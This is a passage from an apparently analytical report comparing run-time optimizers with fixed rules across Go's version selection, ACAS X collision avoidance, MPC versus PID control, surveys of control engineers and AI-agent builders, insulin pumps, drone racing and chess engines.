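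Here is part of Cox's example, in which someone is building program A:

| Module | Needs at least |
|---|---|
| A | B 1.2 and C 1.2 |
| B 1.2 | D 1.3 |
| C 1.2 | D 1.4 |
| D 1.3 and D 1.4 | E 1.2 |

The algorithm starts at A, follows every requirement, and lists each version it reaches: B 1.2, C 1.2, D 1.3, D 1.4 and E 1.2. When a module appears twice, the algorithm keeps the newer version, in this case D 1.4. E 1.3 is also available, but the algorithm ignores it because no module requires it. The algorithm never compares combinations of versions, and a complete implementation takes a few hundred lines of code.

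This works because minimum requirements can't conflict. If C could also exclude a version of D, the problem would be hard again, so Cox lets only the top-level program exclude versions.

Cox wanted an algorithm that was predictable and boring, and he gives an extreme example of what can happen without one. Suppose modules B and C both depend on D, which has reached version 1.99. B accepts only even-numbered versions of D, and C accepts only prime-numbered ones. A program that uses only B gets D 1.98, and one that uses only C gets D 1.97. A program that uses both gets D 1.2 without warning, because 2 is the only even prime.

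He also wanted users to run the versions that authors had tested. *Version selection in Cargo* confirms that Cargo generally chooses the newest version it can. That version may be a few minutes old, and *Minimal Version Selection Revisited* (matklad, 2024) points out that it may not have existed when the author wrote the requirement. But this is an objection to the goal of Cargo's solver, and a solver could just as well prefer old versions. The surprise with the even prime is a better argument against solvers, because it comes from allowing the complicated rules that make a solver necessary.

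Cargo's remedy is a lock file, which records the chosen versions so that later builds can reuse them. In *Pkg3 vs. Go's vgo*, a discussion on a Julia language forum, one participant argues that with a lock file it doesn't matter how the versions were chosen. Developers can test the solver's answer once and then keep it. Cox objects that Cargo ignores a module's lock file when someone else's program uses the module.

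Other package managers did adopt solvers. The Linux distribution openSUSE has used one since 2008, conda uses one for scientific software, and in 2020 Python's pip introduced a resolver that backtracks through combinations of package versions. Bazel, a build tool from Google, later copied Go's approach. Solvers were available to all of these projects, so inability to use one probably doesn't explain why some projects went without. The more likely reason is that Go could still impose a compatibility rule on its users, while pip had to handle a huge number of existing packages with requirements of every kind.

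Go is therefore the clearest of these cases in support of the view that optimizers are worse. Its developers declined a solver because solvers behave unpredictably and because, once Cox had changed the rules, they didn't need one. A faster or more reliable solver would not have changed either reason. But Cox could make search unnecessary only because Go's developers controlled the rules of the problem, which nobody can do for an open-ended problem like curing a disease.

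### An optimizer that stays on the ground

Airliners carry a device that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The current system, TCAS, follows rules that people wrote and adjusted over many years. Even rules written by people can become opaque. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010), a report for the FAA, says that nobody remembers the justification for some of the rules in TCAS.

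In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany. One crew had followed TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, while the other had followed an air traffic controller who told them to do the opposite of what TCAS advised. TCAS's rules did not allow it to reverse its advice to the crew that was following it. Engineers fixed that problem, but Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos argued in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012) that making the system robust in general required a new design.

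Their design, ACAS X, replaces the rules with a table that a computer calculates in advance. The designers divide possible encounters into as many as 10 million states. They estimate how likely each state is to lead to each other state, allowing for pilots who react slowly. Then they assign a large penalty to a near collision and small penalties to alerts and changes of advice. The computer works backward from the moment of the possible collision to find the action with the lowest expected penalty in every state.

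For example, using invented numbers, suppose a near collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an alert carries a penalty of 100. If two aircraft are at the same altitude with one step left, doing nothing leads to a near collision 20% of the time, for an expected penalty of 2,000. Telling the pilot to climb cuts the chance to 1%, for an expected penalty of 0.01 × 10,000 + 100 = 200, so the table entry is "climb". One step earlier, if the system waits, there is a 30% chance that the aircraft will still be at the same altitude, and otherwise they will have drifted safely apart. Waiting therefore has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 200 = 60. An alert has a penalty of at least 100, so the table entry for this step is "wait".

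The real table also sometimes calls for waiting when two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, until it is clearer which will end up higher. This surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

The calculation took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, the system estimates the positions of the aircraft every second and looks up what to do. Because the positions are uncertain, it still makes a small comparison, averaging each advisory's stored scores over the likely positions and picking the advisory with the best average. But all the planning happens before takeoff, much as in explicit MPC.

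Kochenderfer and colleagues favored a table partly because regulators can certify it and manufacturers can install it without translating complicated rules into code. Updating the system only requires uploading a new table. The team tested the design on more than 100,000 recorded encounters, as well as simulated ones, and tuned it over six rounds. It cut the risk of a near collision by nearly half compared with TCAS. It also issued 2,783 more alerts than TCAS on approaches to parallel runways, because the model did not include such approaches. An onboard solver using the same model would have made the same mistake, so the table made the system easier to certify without improving its decisions.

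Approval of ACAS X was slow. *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit* (Bianco) dates the technical standard for the airliner version to September 2018 and its international adoption to November 2022. *Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023) says the FAA's standard took effect in February 2020. The European regulator, EASA, accepted the airliner version as equivalent to the latest TCAS, and FlightGlobal reports that European rules allowed either system from 10 March 2025.

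Despite Bianco's title, airlines don't use ACAS X yet. Maggard reported in September 2023 that nobody had applied to the FAA to certify a unit, and according to AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026), it was still not in service in June 2026. A manager at one equipment maker told AIN that he expects it between 2035 and 2040, because the current rules require it only on completely new types of aircraft. Wagner's *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026) reports that in a simulation of the 2025 collision near Washington, ACAS X warned the crew 8 seconds earlier than TCAS did. Regulators have approved the better system, and the remaining obstacle is that airlines have little reason to pay for it until they are required to.

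ACAS X is only partly a case of declining an optimizer, since its designers used one on the ground to compute the table that the aircraft carries. They kept the optimizer off the aircraft because a table was easier to certify and an onboard solver wasn't needed. Better onboard computers could probably run a solver, but it would add little because the table already covers every state in the model. This could change if the tables became too large. *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Julian, Lopez and colleagues, already describes ways to shrink them.

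### Airliners and refineries

Refineries and airliners seem to fit the approver prediction. A refinery's managers can approve their own controller and keep the extra profit, while an aircraft manufacturer has to satisfy a regulator that gains nothing from better performance. Samad and colleagues found PID loops on airliners in 2020, when refineries were running MPC. These loops are gain-scheduled, meaning that their gains change with conditions such as airspeed, because a control surface has a stronger effect at high speed.

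Samad and colleagues note that flight engineers can derive a model from the equations of motion, while refineries usually have to fit one to data. An aircraft manufacturer can also use the same model for many identical aircraft. If the cost of the model were the main obstacle everywhere, aircraft manufacturers should have adopted MPC before refineries did. Skogestad agrees that models are easier to get for mechanical systems, yet he finds that simpler controllers still dominate in cars and aircraft. Something other than model cost must be keeping MPC out of airliners, which strengthens the case that certification matters.

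Certification may not be why refineries use model predictive control (MPC) and airliner flight controls don't. Flight controls have to react quickly, so they are more like the PID loops that refineries have kept than the slower MPC layer above those loops. Both industries use PID for fast control, and in refineries this has little to do with aviation-style certification. The difference between the industries looks much smaller when we compare similar jobs.

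Samad and colleagues also mention that aircraft engineers use advanced control methods extensively when they design and verify controllers. This and the ACAS X case suggest that aviation's evaluators accept the results of optimization more readily than they accept search during a flight.

The comparison therefore gives the approver prediction only a little support. Airliners probably use PID because solvers are hard to verify, flight control demands speed, and PID already works. Better proofs and faster chips could remove the first two reasons. A cleaner test would compare the same flight controller on a cargo drone and on a passenger aircraft, under different rules. Evidence from airliners will take a long time to arrive, since even an approved table may take more than fifteen years to reach the cockpit.

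### What chosen cases cannot establish

Go is a clear case of engineers declining a reliable optimizer, which is enough to disprove the claim that they always use one when they have it. But the four refusals and four adoptions in this report were hand-picked, so they can't show how common either choice is.

Estimating how often engineers decline an available optimizer would require a list of projects compiled without knowing what each one chose. Package managers come closest to allowing this, since there are few enough well-known ones to check them all. Among the handful discussed above, solvers are more common than Go's method, so a report that mentioned only Go would give the wrong impression of package managers.

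The reasons are also hard to check. Cox was arguing for his own algorithm, and Skogestad has spent much of his career on simple controllers. Their arguments may be right, but the evidence would be much stronger if either had described a team that built both versions for the same job, ran them for a few years and then removed the optimizer.

The cases also differ in difficulty. Engineers declined search for a single tank, for version rules that Go had deliberately made easy, and for encounters that fit in a table. They adopted it for schedules with thousands of interacting decisions. We would expect this pattern if most problems are too easy to need search, but eight hand-picked cases are too few to tell whether it holds in general.

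## What practitioners say in surveys and interviews

Asking many engineers might give a fairer picture than relying on advocates such as Skogestad and Cox. If engineers avoided optimizers because they could not make them reliable, we would expect them to complain about slowness, failures and certification, but if they avoided them because optimizers are worse, we would expect them to say that a simpler design works just as well.

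Control engineers answered a relevant survey in 2018, and people who build AI agents answered another in 2025.

### How control engineers rate MPC

In March 2018 the industry committee of IFAC, the International Federation of Automatic Control, asked its own members to rate the impact of PID and 15 more advanced methods and tools. Samad and colleagues, who sit on the committee, report that 66 of its 77 members answered. The table gives the share who saw high impact for six of the items:

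| Technology | High impact now | High impact in future | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID control | 91% | 78% | −13 |
| Model predictive control (MPC) | 62% | 85% | +23 |
| System identification (fitting models to data) | 65% | 72% | +7 |
| Robust control | 26% | 42% | +16 |
| Nonlinear control | 21% | 42% | +21 |
| Adaptive control | 18% | 44% | +26 |

The members expected MPC to overtake PID, and engineers would hardly predict that for a method they thought was worse. This seems to support the view that engineers avoided optimizers because they could not make them reliable.

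But the members rated 14 of the 15 advanced items higher for the future than for the present. The average rise, leaving out MPC, was about 18 points, so MPC's rise of 23 was only slightly above average, though it also had less room to rise than most. Much of MPC's predicted rise may just reflect general optimism about the field.

A method's impact is also different from its merit. PID can have a huge impact because it is cheap and widely used, even if another method would work better on many of the machines that use it. A member could rate MPC highly because of what it did for refineries and still think it a poor choice for most other jobs.

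Members from different industries largely agreed about MPC. It got a high rating from 59% of the 34 members with a background in the process industries, 64% of the 14 from aerospace and 60% of the 10 from the car industry. The committee asked about impact in any sector, so an aerospace engineer may have been thinking of refineries rather than airliners, which fly with PID loops. With only 14 people in the aerospace group, one changed answer would move its figure by seven points.

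They agreed much less about robust control, which 36% of the aerospace group but only 9% of the process group rated highly. Robust control usually produces a fixed rule designed to keep the system stable even if the engineers' model is somewhat wrong. Only about a quarter of the committee thought robust control had had a high impact, although Samad and colleagues mention that Seagate has shipped billions of disk-drive parts that rely on it. They conclude that control experts are broadly unaware of where industry uses advanced methods. If so, MPC's higher rating may partly reflect how well known it is.

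The top of the ranking seems stable. *The Industry-Academia split in Control Systems* (Thapliyal, 2019) describes an earlier survey in which 23 committee members also put PID first and MPC second. Most of them disagreed that advanced control has little relevance to industry's problems.

### Did the forecast come true?

The forecast's target year isn't entirely clear. Samad and colleagues mention a ten-year horizon in their text and a five-year one above their table. IFAC (2019) described the question as a best guess about five years ahead, so the members were probably thinking of about 2023.

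The committee does not appear to have repeated the survey since. The closest thing to a check on the forecast is Hägglund and Guzmán's 2024 statement that PID still covers more than 90% of industrial control solutions. This is weak evidence against the forecast, because the only reference they give for the statement is a book from 2012, and they were addressing a conference on PID. A count of controllers also can't show whether the forecast was right, because MPC usually works by setting targets for PID loops, so its impact can grow without replacing any of them.

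Past forecasts of this kind have a poor record, though. Hägglund and Guzmán recall that academics in the 1970s and 1980s expected adaptive controllers, which adjust their own settings as they run, to replace PID. These proved fragile, and industry rarely uses them today. Fuzzy controllers were the next candidate in the 1990s and did no better. Even so, the 2018 committee expected adaptive control to gain more ground than MPC.

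### Cost and upkeep

The committee asked for ratings but did not ask why companies use or avoid each method. Samad and colleagues give their own reasons, which include the slow chips, certification and old equipment described earlier. They also emphasize the need to know the industry as well as the mathematics and, above all, cost.

Samad and colleagues' evidence on cost comes from a separate survey, which asked people in industry to rank twelve possible drivers of improvement for their next products. Cost reduction was among the top three in seven of eight sectors, and came first in aerospace, energy and the process industries. Performance was not in the top three in the process industries, which had the most respondents (31). Samad and colleagues point out that researchers almost always promote a new controller on its performance. An engineer might therefore agree that MPC controls better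 but still decide not to buy it.

"It costs too much" fits either explanation, depending on whether the money pays for fast chips and certification or for keeping a model accurate.

Much of the cost of model predictive control (MPC) is upkeep. Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues argue in *Model Predictive Control in Industry* that many industries need MPC that is easier for a limited workforce to use, not necessarily better algorithms. Several of them work for Honeywell, which sells MPC, or for the oil company Saudi Aramco, so they have no obvious reason to disparage the method.

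Hägglund and Guzmán give an example of why MPC is hard to use. Suppose a plant has to replace a sensor with one that has a different signal range, without stopping production. With PID, the operators switch the affected loops to manual, install the sensor, retune and switch back. With MPC, it is hard to put part of the plant in manual while the rest keeps running, and somebody then has to update the model.

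On the other hand, Samad and colleagues say that Honeywell's MPC system for ethylene plants needs little maintenance. A plant either assigns half of one engineer's time to it or has Honeywell staff visit every quarter. The system typically increases production by $1.5 million to $3 million a year, which easily pays for half an engineer, but the same upkeep would make no sense in a plant that stood to gain $50,000. Both accounts can be accurate, and together they suggest that upkeep rules out MPC mainly where there is little to gain from it.

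Engineers who adopted an optimizer tend to talk about what it can do. General Motors uses MPC to control torque in mass-produced turbocharged gasoline engines, which Samad and colleagues call an industry first. The controller's developers credited MPC with coordinating several actuators at once, respecting limits, and leaving room for new requirements. PJM had similar reasons for changing its scheduling software. The GM case counts a little against the stakes prediction, since a fault in an engine controller could lead to an expensive recall.

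### What the builders of AI agents report

An AI agent here means a system in which a language model uses tools to carry out a task with several steps. Such a system may never compare alternatives, so it is not necessarily an embedded optimizer. But an agent that plans its own steps is closer to run-time search than one that follows steps an engineer wrote, so choosing between these two kinds of agent resembles choosing between an optimizer and a fixed rule.

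Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, studied this choice from April to November 2025. They collected 306 survey responses, 86 of them about systems in production or pilot, and interviewed the teams behind 20 deployed systems.

In 16 of the 20 interview cases, engineers had fixed the workflow in advance. For example, one system that helps clinicians get approval from insurers always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model has some freedom within each step but can't change the order or the overall objective. In the survey, 68% of the deployed systems ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% ran for fewer than five. The limits were looser when Pan and colleagues included prototypes and research systems. They think this suggests that teams reduce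 their systems' autonomy before deploying them, although the study did not follow individual systems over time.

The study concludes that organizations deliberately trade capability for control because control makes the systems more reliable. Six of the teams let their agents read data but not change anything. Others ran theirs in a sandbox or hid the production system behind a limited set of commands. More than half of the surveyed systems served the organization's own employees, and the interviewed teams said they started internally because mistakes do less harm there, which is consistent with the stakes prediction.

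Reliability was the main complaint, but the survey evidence for this comes from only 29 respondents. When they ranked five categories, 11 of them (38%) put "core technical performance" first, and that category covers scalability, response time and computing resources as well as reliability.

The interviews are more informative because the teams described specific problems. Seven teams had too few tests to know how well their system worked, and relied on experts while they built more tests. Five teams' systems made more mistakes on more complicated tasks, especially when combining different kinds of data. Five teams had trouble fitting the agent into older systems with their own security and compliance rules.

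Only about 15% of respondents considered delay a serious obstacle, and two-thirds of the deployed systems could take minutes or longer to respond. Unlike engineers designing controllers for 8-bit chips, the agent builders had enough computing power, but their systems made mistakes and they lacked good ways to find out how often.

The survey's transparency and governance category, which includes explaining the system's decisions, ranked first for only one respondent (3%). The respondents were builders, however, and the people who approve or buy the systems may care more about opacity.

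### Would freer agents be better?

The complaints about reliability support the inability explanation only if teams would give their agents more freedom once they could trust them. Among respondents who had compared their agent with an alternative, 83% preferred the agent, which seems to suggest that teams would give agents more freedom.

The 83% figure is weaker than it sounds, because only 39% had made a comparison. The percentages fit a base of 31, the number who answered a related question on evaluation, which would mean that 12 people had made a comparison and the 83% is ten of them. All of them build agents for a living or for research. More importantly, the alternative was ordinary software or human work, so the result suggests that agents can improve on what they replaced, but it doesn't show whether an agent that plans for itself would do better than one with a fixed workflow.

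Some teams may have little use for a freer agent. Pan and colleagues say that the fixed workflows often come from existing business processes. If a company already knows which checks an insurance claim needs, and in what order, the agent doesn't need to search for a plan. This supports the simplicity explanation more than either of the two main ones.

A more capable model doesn't automatically make a system more reliable. Teams write their instructions and tests around one model's behavior, and a newer model can break them. For this reason, some teams had to keep running an old model alongside the new one.

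Pan and colleagues also suggest that human oversight may remain a deliberate design principle even as the technology improves. That would count against the view that engineers limit agents only because they cannot make them reliable. If people want to approve an agent's decisions even when it rarely makes mistakes, better reliability alone will not remove the limits.

But most of the reasons teams gave for overseeing their agents could go away. People check the output because automatic tests are missing and because the work needs expert knowledge. The one team that let its agent explore freely was moving code between versions of Spark, a data-processing system, and could run the agent in a sandbox and test the result automatically. This is only one case, but it suggests that teams loosen control when they can check the work well. Agents have improved a great deal since the last interview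 in November 2025, and what teams have done since then is better evidence than what they predicted.

### Unreliable or just unfamiliar?

Neither group is a random sample of engineers. IFAC asked its national member organizations and technical committees to nominate people for the industry committee, existing members suggested others, and by October 2019 academics held 37 of its 95 seats. Pan and colleagues found respondents largely through their own professional networks and events for people who build agents, and focused on systems that had reached users. The 20 cases probably exclude teams that tried an open-ended agent and gave up, as well as teams that decided an ordinary script was enough, so it's hard to say which way the sample is biased.

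People may also call a method unreliable when they just don't know it well. An operator who has tuned PID loops for twenty years might blame MPC itself if it performs badly one night, but blame a sticky valve if a PID loop does the same. The agent builders seem less likely to make this mistake, because they had built the systems they were complaining about and could say where those systems failed.

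Unfamiliarity can also make a method unreliable in practice. If a sensor changes and nobody on site can update the model, the controller may stay off for weeks, however good its solver is. Training the staff would fix this, so in that sense the problem is an inability to make the optimizer reliable. But a small plant may never find the training worth paying for, and then PID is the better design.

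Researchers could question the same operators before model predictive control is installed and again after a year or two of use, while logging actual failures, to learn whether operators distrust it because it fails or because it is unfamiliar. If their complaints faded and the failure rate stayed the same, most of the original distrust came from unfamiliarity.

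## Head-to-head tests of optimizers against fixed rules

To find out which design does a job better, somebody has to give an optimizer and a fixed rule the same task and measure the results, because operators' complaints can't show this. A reliable optimizer should win if engineers avoided optimizers only because they couldn't make them reliable, but if optimizers are worse, the fixed rule should win or do equally well with fewer resources. Researchers have run such tests on insulin pumps, racing drones and board games.

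### Insulin pumps

An artificial pancreas is a glucose sensor and an insulin pump, connected by a controller that decides how much insulin to give a person with type 1 diabetes. This is difficult because insulin acts slowly and the pump can't take back what it has delivered. Developers had long argued over whether PID or model predictive control (MPC) did this better when Harvard's engineering school announced the first randomized head-to-head trial (Harvard SEAS, 2016).

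Twenty adults used each controller for one supervised 27.5-hour session, in random order. They announced dinner and breakfast to the controller but not the lunch that followed, which had 65 grams of carbohydrate. MPC kept their glucose in the target range 74.4% of the time, against 63.7% for PID, a difference equivalent to about two and a half hours a day. In the five hours after the unannounced lunch, average glucose was 181 mg/dL with MPC and 220 mg/dL with PID. The time that glucose was dangerously low did not differ significantly between the controllers.

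*Response to Comment on Pinsker et al.* reports that the trial team designed both controllers from the same model of the body and tuned them on the same simulator. PID did slightly but not significantly better on simulated patients, but MPC did better on real ones, which is a good reason to distrust comparisons made only in simulation. MPC also gave about the same total dose as PID but at different times, as one would expect from a controller that looks ahead.

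The team tested each controller for about a day, using fairly generic versions of both. Two team members held patents on the MPC algorithm and were receiving royalties. The tuning procedure seems fair, but someone with a stake in PID might have built a better PID controller.

In a later study of commercial pumps, PID did better than MPC after an unannounced meal. *The CRUMB study* (Lo Presti, Scirè Calabrisotto and colleagues, 2026) followed 20 adolescents, half of whom wore a Medtronic pump that uses PID and half a Tandem pump that the study classifies as MPC. Two hours after an unannounced breakfast, glucose had risen by an average of 56 mg/dL on the PID pump and 87 mg/dL on the MPC pump. When the adolescents announced the meal, the two-hour rise did not differ significantly between the pumps.

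This evidence is weaker than it looks. The study randomized the order of the announced and unannounced meals, but each adolescent kept their own pump, and the two pumps used different glucose sensors. The reported p-values are consistent with a calculation that treats all 60 unannounced meals on each pump as independent, although only ten people wore each one. Lo Presti and colleagues also suggest an explanation that has little to do with search, which is that the Tandem pump gives only 60% of the correction dose it calculates, at most once an hour, while the Medtronic pump can correct every five minutes. These cautious limits on the optimizer's output may have decided the result.

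Larger comparisons don't establish which approach is better. *Effectiveness and safety of a model predictive control (MPC) algorithm*, a meta-analysis, found that MPC systems added 12.6 percentage points of time in range over conventional treatment and PID systems added 9.6. But the confidence interval for PID ran from −3.7 to 22.9, so PID could be much better than MPC or no better than conventional treatment. In *One-year follow-up comparison of two hybrid closed-loop systems*, which did not assign pumps at random, time in range was 71% with the Medtronic pump and 68% with the other system. Khan, Sivanantham and colleagues (2026), in *Real‐world glycaemic outcomes observed with the use of Medtronic 780G, Tandem Control‐IQ*, noted that nobody had directly compared the commercial systems in a randomized trial.

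A third kind of controller, a fixed rule that copies an optimizer, may matter more in the long run. The University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) describes a trial in which 15 adults spent 20 hours on an advanced optimizing controller and 20 hours on a neural network. The network kept their glucose in range 86% of the time, compared with 87% for the optimizer, and needed a sixth of the computation. According to the trial's protocol, *Adaptive Motif-Based Control (AMBC)* (2023), the network was an implementation of the university's own MPC algorithm, so it was a copy of the optimizer it was tested against.

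Such copies can be very small. The review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports a pilot study in which Pryor and colleagues shrank a network of this kind from about 3,500 kilobytes to 11. Its small automatic doses stayed within about 0.03 units of insulin of the original algorithm's 99% of the time. This is the same idea as the precomputed tables of explicit MPC, except that the network approximates the answers instead of storing them exactly.

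### Drone racing

Racing drones must fly through a series of gates in order as fast as they can. In *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, Song, Romero and colleagues (2023) compared a small neural network with two MPC controllers. They trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and adjusts itself to earn more reward. After training, the network only maps the drone's state to a command, so it is a fixed rule.

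The first MPC controller, trajectory tracking, follows a time-optimal flight plan that takes hours to compute beforehand. The second, contouring control, gets a path without timings and computes during the flight how fast to follow it. All three methods used the same simplified model of the drone. In simulation, each flew the drone from 50 random starting positions. The table gives the share of successful flights and the average lap time.

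| Tested on | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified simulator | 44%, 4.92 s | 76%, 5.03 s | 100%, 5.14 s |
| Realistic simulator | 0% | 20%, 5.34 s | 100%, 5.26 s |
| Real drone | 0% | 50%, 5.54 s | 85%, 5.35 s |

The optimizers were slightly faster when the model was accurate but crashed when it was wrong. A time-optimal plan uses all the drone's thrust, leaving none to correct errors. Earlier work had made both MPC methods reliable on real drones by slowing them to 6.12 seconds a lap for trajectory tracking and 5.8 seconds for contouring control.

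Song and colleagues then tested whether the network won because reinforcement learning is better at optimizing. They trained a network on the same objective as the trajectory-tracking controller, staying close to the planned trajectory. The network followed the trajectory less closely than MPC did, so reinforcement learning was the weaker optimizer.

Next they kept the learning method and changed the objective. One network learned to track the trajectory, and another learned to make progress toward the next gate. At each step the second network's reward was

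$$r_k = \|g_k - p_{k-1}\| - \|g_k - p_k\| - b\,\|\omega_k\|$$

where $g_k$ is the center of the next gate, $p_k$ is the drone's position and $\omega_k$ is how fast it is rotating. The first two terms measure how much closer the drone got to the gate, and the last discourages wild spinning. There was also a penalty of 10 for a crash and a bonus of 10 for finishing. On the realistic simulator, the trajectory-tracking network failed and the gate-progress network got through every gate.

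They attribute the learned controller's advantage to a better objective, not to harder optimization. Staying near a planned line doesn't matter in a race. If a gust pushes the drone off the line, the tracking controller tries to return it to the position planned for that moment, even if the maneuver is impossible or leads into a gate. The gate-progress network heads for the gate from wherever the drone is.

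The MPC controllers used the worse objective because their solvers could not optimize the better one. Minimizing race time with the full model takes hours, and classic optimal-control methods can't optimize the gate-progress reward. So the optimizers lost partly because of the limits of their solvers, and a solver that could minimize race time in milliseconds might do much better. But it would still need a good model of the drone, whereas the network coped with a poor one.

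The comparison was probably fair to MPC, since Romero had also led the work on contouring control. But it covered only a drone flying a known track indoors, with a motion-capture system supplying its almost exact position. *Race to Recovery* (2026) finds the same result more widely, and calls reinforcement learning the strongest demonstrated approach to racing and drifting at the limit of a vehicle's grip.

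### Chess without looking ahead

Chess engines normally search through possible moves and replies. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of an engine's strength a network could learn. They took positions from 10 million human games and had the engine Stockfish score every legal move in each position, spending 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15 billion scores and would have taken a single computer about 24 years. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the scores.

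The network scores each legal move, and the program plays the one with the highest score. The program still compares the immediate moves, but it never works through the opponent's replies. Memorization can't explain its play, because almost every new game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. It earned a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people in fast online games.

Programs that looked ahead were still much stronger. The table gives Elo ratings from a tournament among the programs. A 400-point rating lead means winning about 91% of the available game points. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero combine a trained network with search, so Ruoss and colleagues could test each engine's network with and without search.

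| Program | Without looking ahead | Looking ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The new network, and Stockfish as its teacher | 2299 | 2711 |
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |

Search added between 410 and 480 points in each case, and it did not always take longer. Leela took about 117 milliseconds a move without search and 116 with it, because the test without search ran the network separately on the result of every legal move. A faster version of Leela, which outputs a move directly, took 4 milliseconds and scored 2292, 566 points below the version with search.

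The gap was smaller on puzzles. The new network solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles and AlphaZero with search solved 95.6%, though Stockfish solved 99.8%. The network had more trouble converting winning positions. When several moves all looked certain to win, it could switch between plans from one move to the next and make no progress. The team fixed this by letting Stockfish, which uses search, choose among the top moves in such positions.

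Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a similar network and tested it on unfamiliar positions. They removed from its training data every position with a set of pieces that only pawn promotion can produce, such as three white queens. The network's move matched Stockfish's first choice 56% of the time on ordinary positions, about 31% on the kinds of position they had removed, and 2% on artificial boards with up to 15 knights.

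Some of that drop may come from scoring moves by whether they matched Stockfish's, since a player with three queens often has many winning moves. On puzzles with only one good move, accuracy fell much less, from 70.5% on ordinary boards to 67.7% on boards of the removed kinds. So the network handled mild novelty quite well but extreme novelty very badly. At Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting position, it was also weaker than engines that search.

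Search can also fail in new situations. In Horde, another variant, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. Standard Stockfish can't play Horde because there is no white king to checkmate, so Mészáros and colleagues had to use a version that supports the variant's rules.

### The price of search in training

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much training a network needs to replace part of what search provides in Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. On the largest board, he varied how many positions a network could examine before each move, from 1 to 512.

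For every tenfold increase in training computation, a player could do with about one-fifteenth of the search and stay equally strong, until there was no search left to remove. If $T$ is the training computation and $S$ the search per move, two equally strong players satisfy roughly

$$\frac{S_2}{S_1} = \left(\frac{T_2}{T_1}\right)^{-1.18}$$

because $\log_{10} 15 \approx 1.18$. Jones had expected run-time computation to be much cheaper than training and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. His explanation is that a search only has to improve the move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. This is the same consideration that drives the budget model in the third section.

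At this exchange rate, the better choice depends on how much the product will be used. Suppose training costs $100,000 and search over the product's life costs $2 million. Ten times as much training would cost $1 million but cut the search cost to about $133,000, so the total would fall from $2.1 million to about $1.13 million. If the product were used a tenth as much, the extra training would raise the total from $300,000 to more than $1 million. The extra training is worthwhile only if lifetime search would otherwise cost more than about 9.6 times as much as the original training.

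This rate applies to one game, played on the same board the networks had trained on. The training needed for perfect play also rose sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and column, so the training needed to replace search with a network grows quickly with the size of the problem.

Language models have no single exchange rate between training and run-time computation, partly because they can use extra run-time computation in several ways. One is to generate many answers in the hope that one is right. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that developers who plan to do this should train a smaller model on far more data than the usual formula recommends. Training and search work together here because a small, well-trained model uses little computation on each attempt.

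Generating several candidate answers still leaves the problem of picking the right one. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyzes a simplified model in which a scoring system picks the best of several candidates. In this model, generating more candidates was a better use of computation than more training when the scoring was good and the task was easy enough, but the advantage shrank as the task got harder. This is roughly what one would expect from the optimizer's curse.

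Another way is to let the model reason longer. In small experiments, *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that more reasoning steps could make up for shorter training examples. But when the training data lacked part of what the task required, more reasoning made the answers worse.

*There Is No Free Loop* (2026) measured how much extra training a third method is worth. In this method, a model runs some of its layers more than once. This repeats a computation without comparing options, so it isn't search in the strict sense. After training on 5 billion tokens (pieces of text), a looped model was as good as an ordinary twin trained on 18% more tokens. Looping increased the computation used in training by 16% to 25%, depending on how one counts, so the gain roughly matched the added training computation. That comparison leaves out the extra computation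 for each token the model later produced. After only 0.15 billion tokens, the looped model was worse than its twin.

The language-model results complicate the idea that run-time search is the way to handle new situations. A chess engine can apply exact rules even in an unusual position, but a language model that reasons for longer still has only its training to draw on, and it is least reliable in situations that training barely covered.

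### What replaced the solver

Learned fixed rules did well in these tests when the situations resembled their training. One matched an MPC algorithm at ordinary insulin control, another won on a known race track, and a third came close to an engine with search on standard chess puzzles. Search was still clearly better in full games of chess, where small errors add up and nearly every game reaches new positions. The drone race is a partial exception, because the drone behaved differently from the model and the network handled this better than the solvers did. But the course was the same each time, and the solvers used that same faulty model during the flight.

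None of this favors the kind of design most common in the engineering record. The networks that matched or beat solvers were heavily optimized at design time, and two of them learned directly from an optimizer's answers. A network may also do some search inside its layers. Only the insulin studies compared an optimizer with a simple rule that an engineer can read, and their results conflict on which is better.

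The networks are also harder to inspect than the solvers they would replace. An engineer can read an MPC controller's model and limits, but the drone's network has neither in readable form. When a network copies a solver, evaluators can at least compare the two across thousands of cases, as Pryor and colleagues did with insulin doses. Nobody can check the drone's network that way, because no solver could optimize the objective it was trained on.

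All these tasks had a score that everyone accepted, such as time in range, lap time or games won. Solvers need such a score to choose an action, and trained systems need one to learn from. None of these tests covers the case where an engineer can't say exactly what a good result looks like and may have to write the rule by hand.

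## What evolution, training and automated program search produce

If engineers avoided optimizers mainly because they didn't trust them, natural selection and neural network training should produce run-time search much more readily than engineers do, since neither process depends on anyone trusting the result.

### Why most animals don't plan

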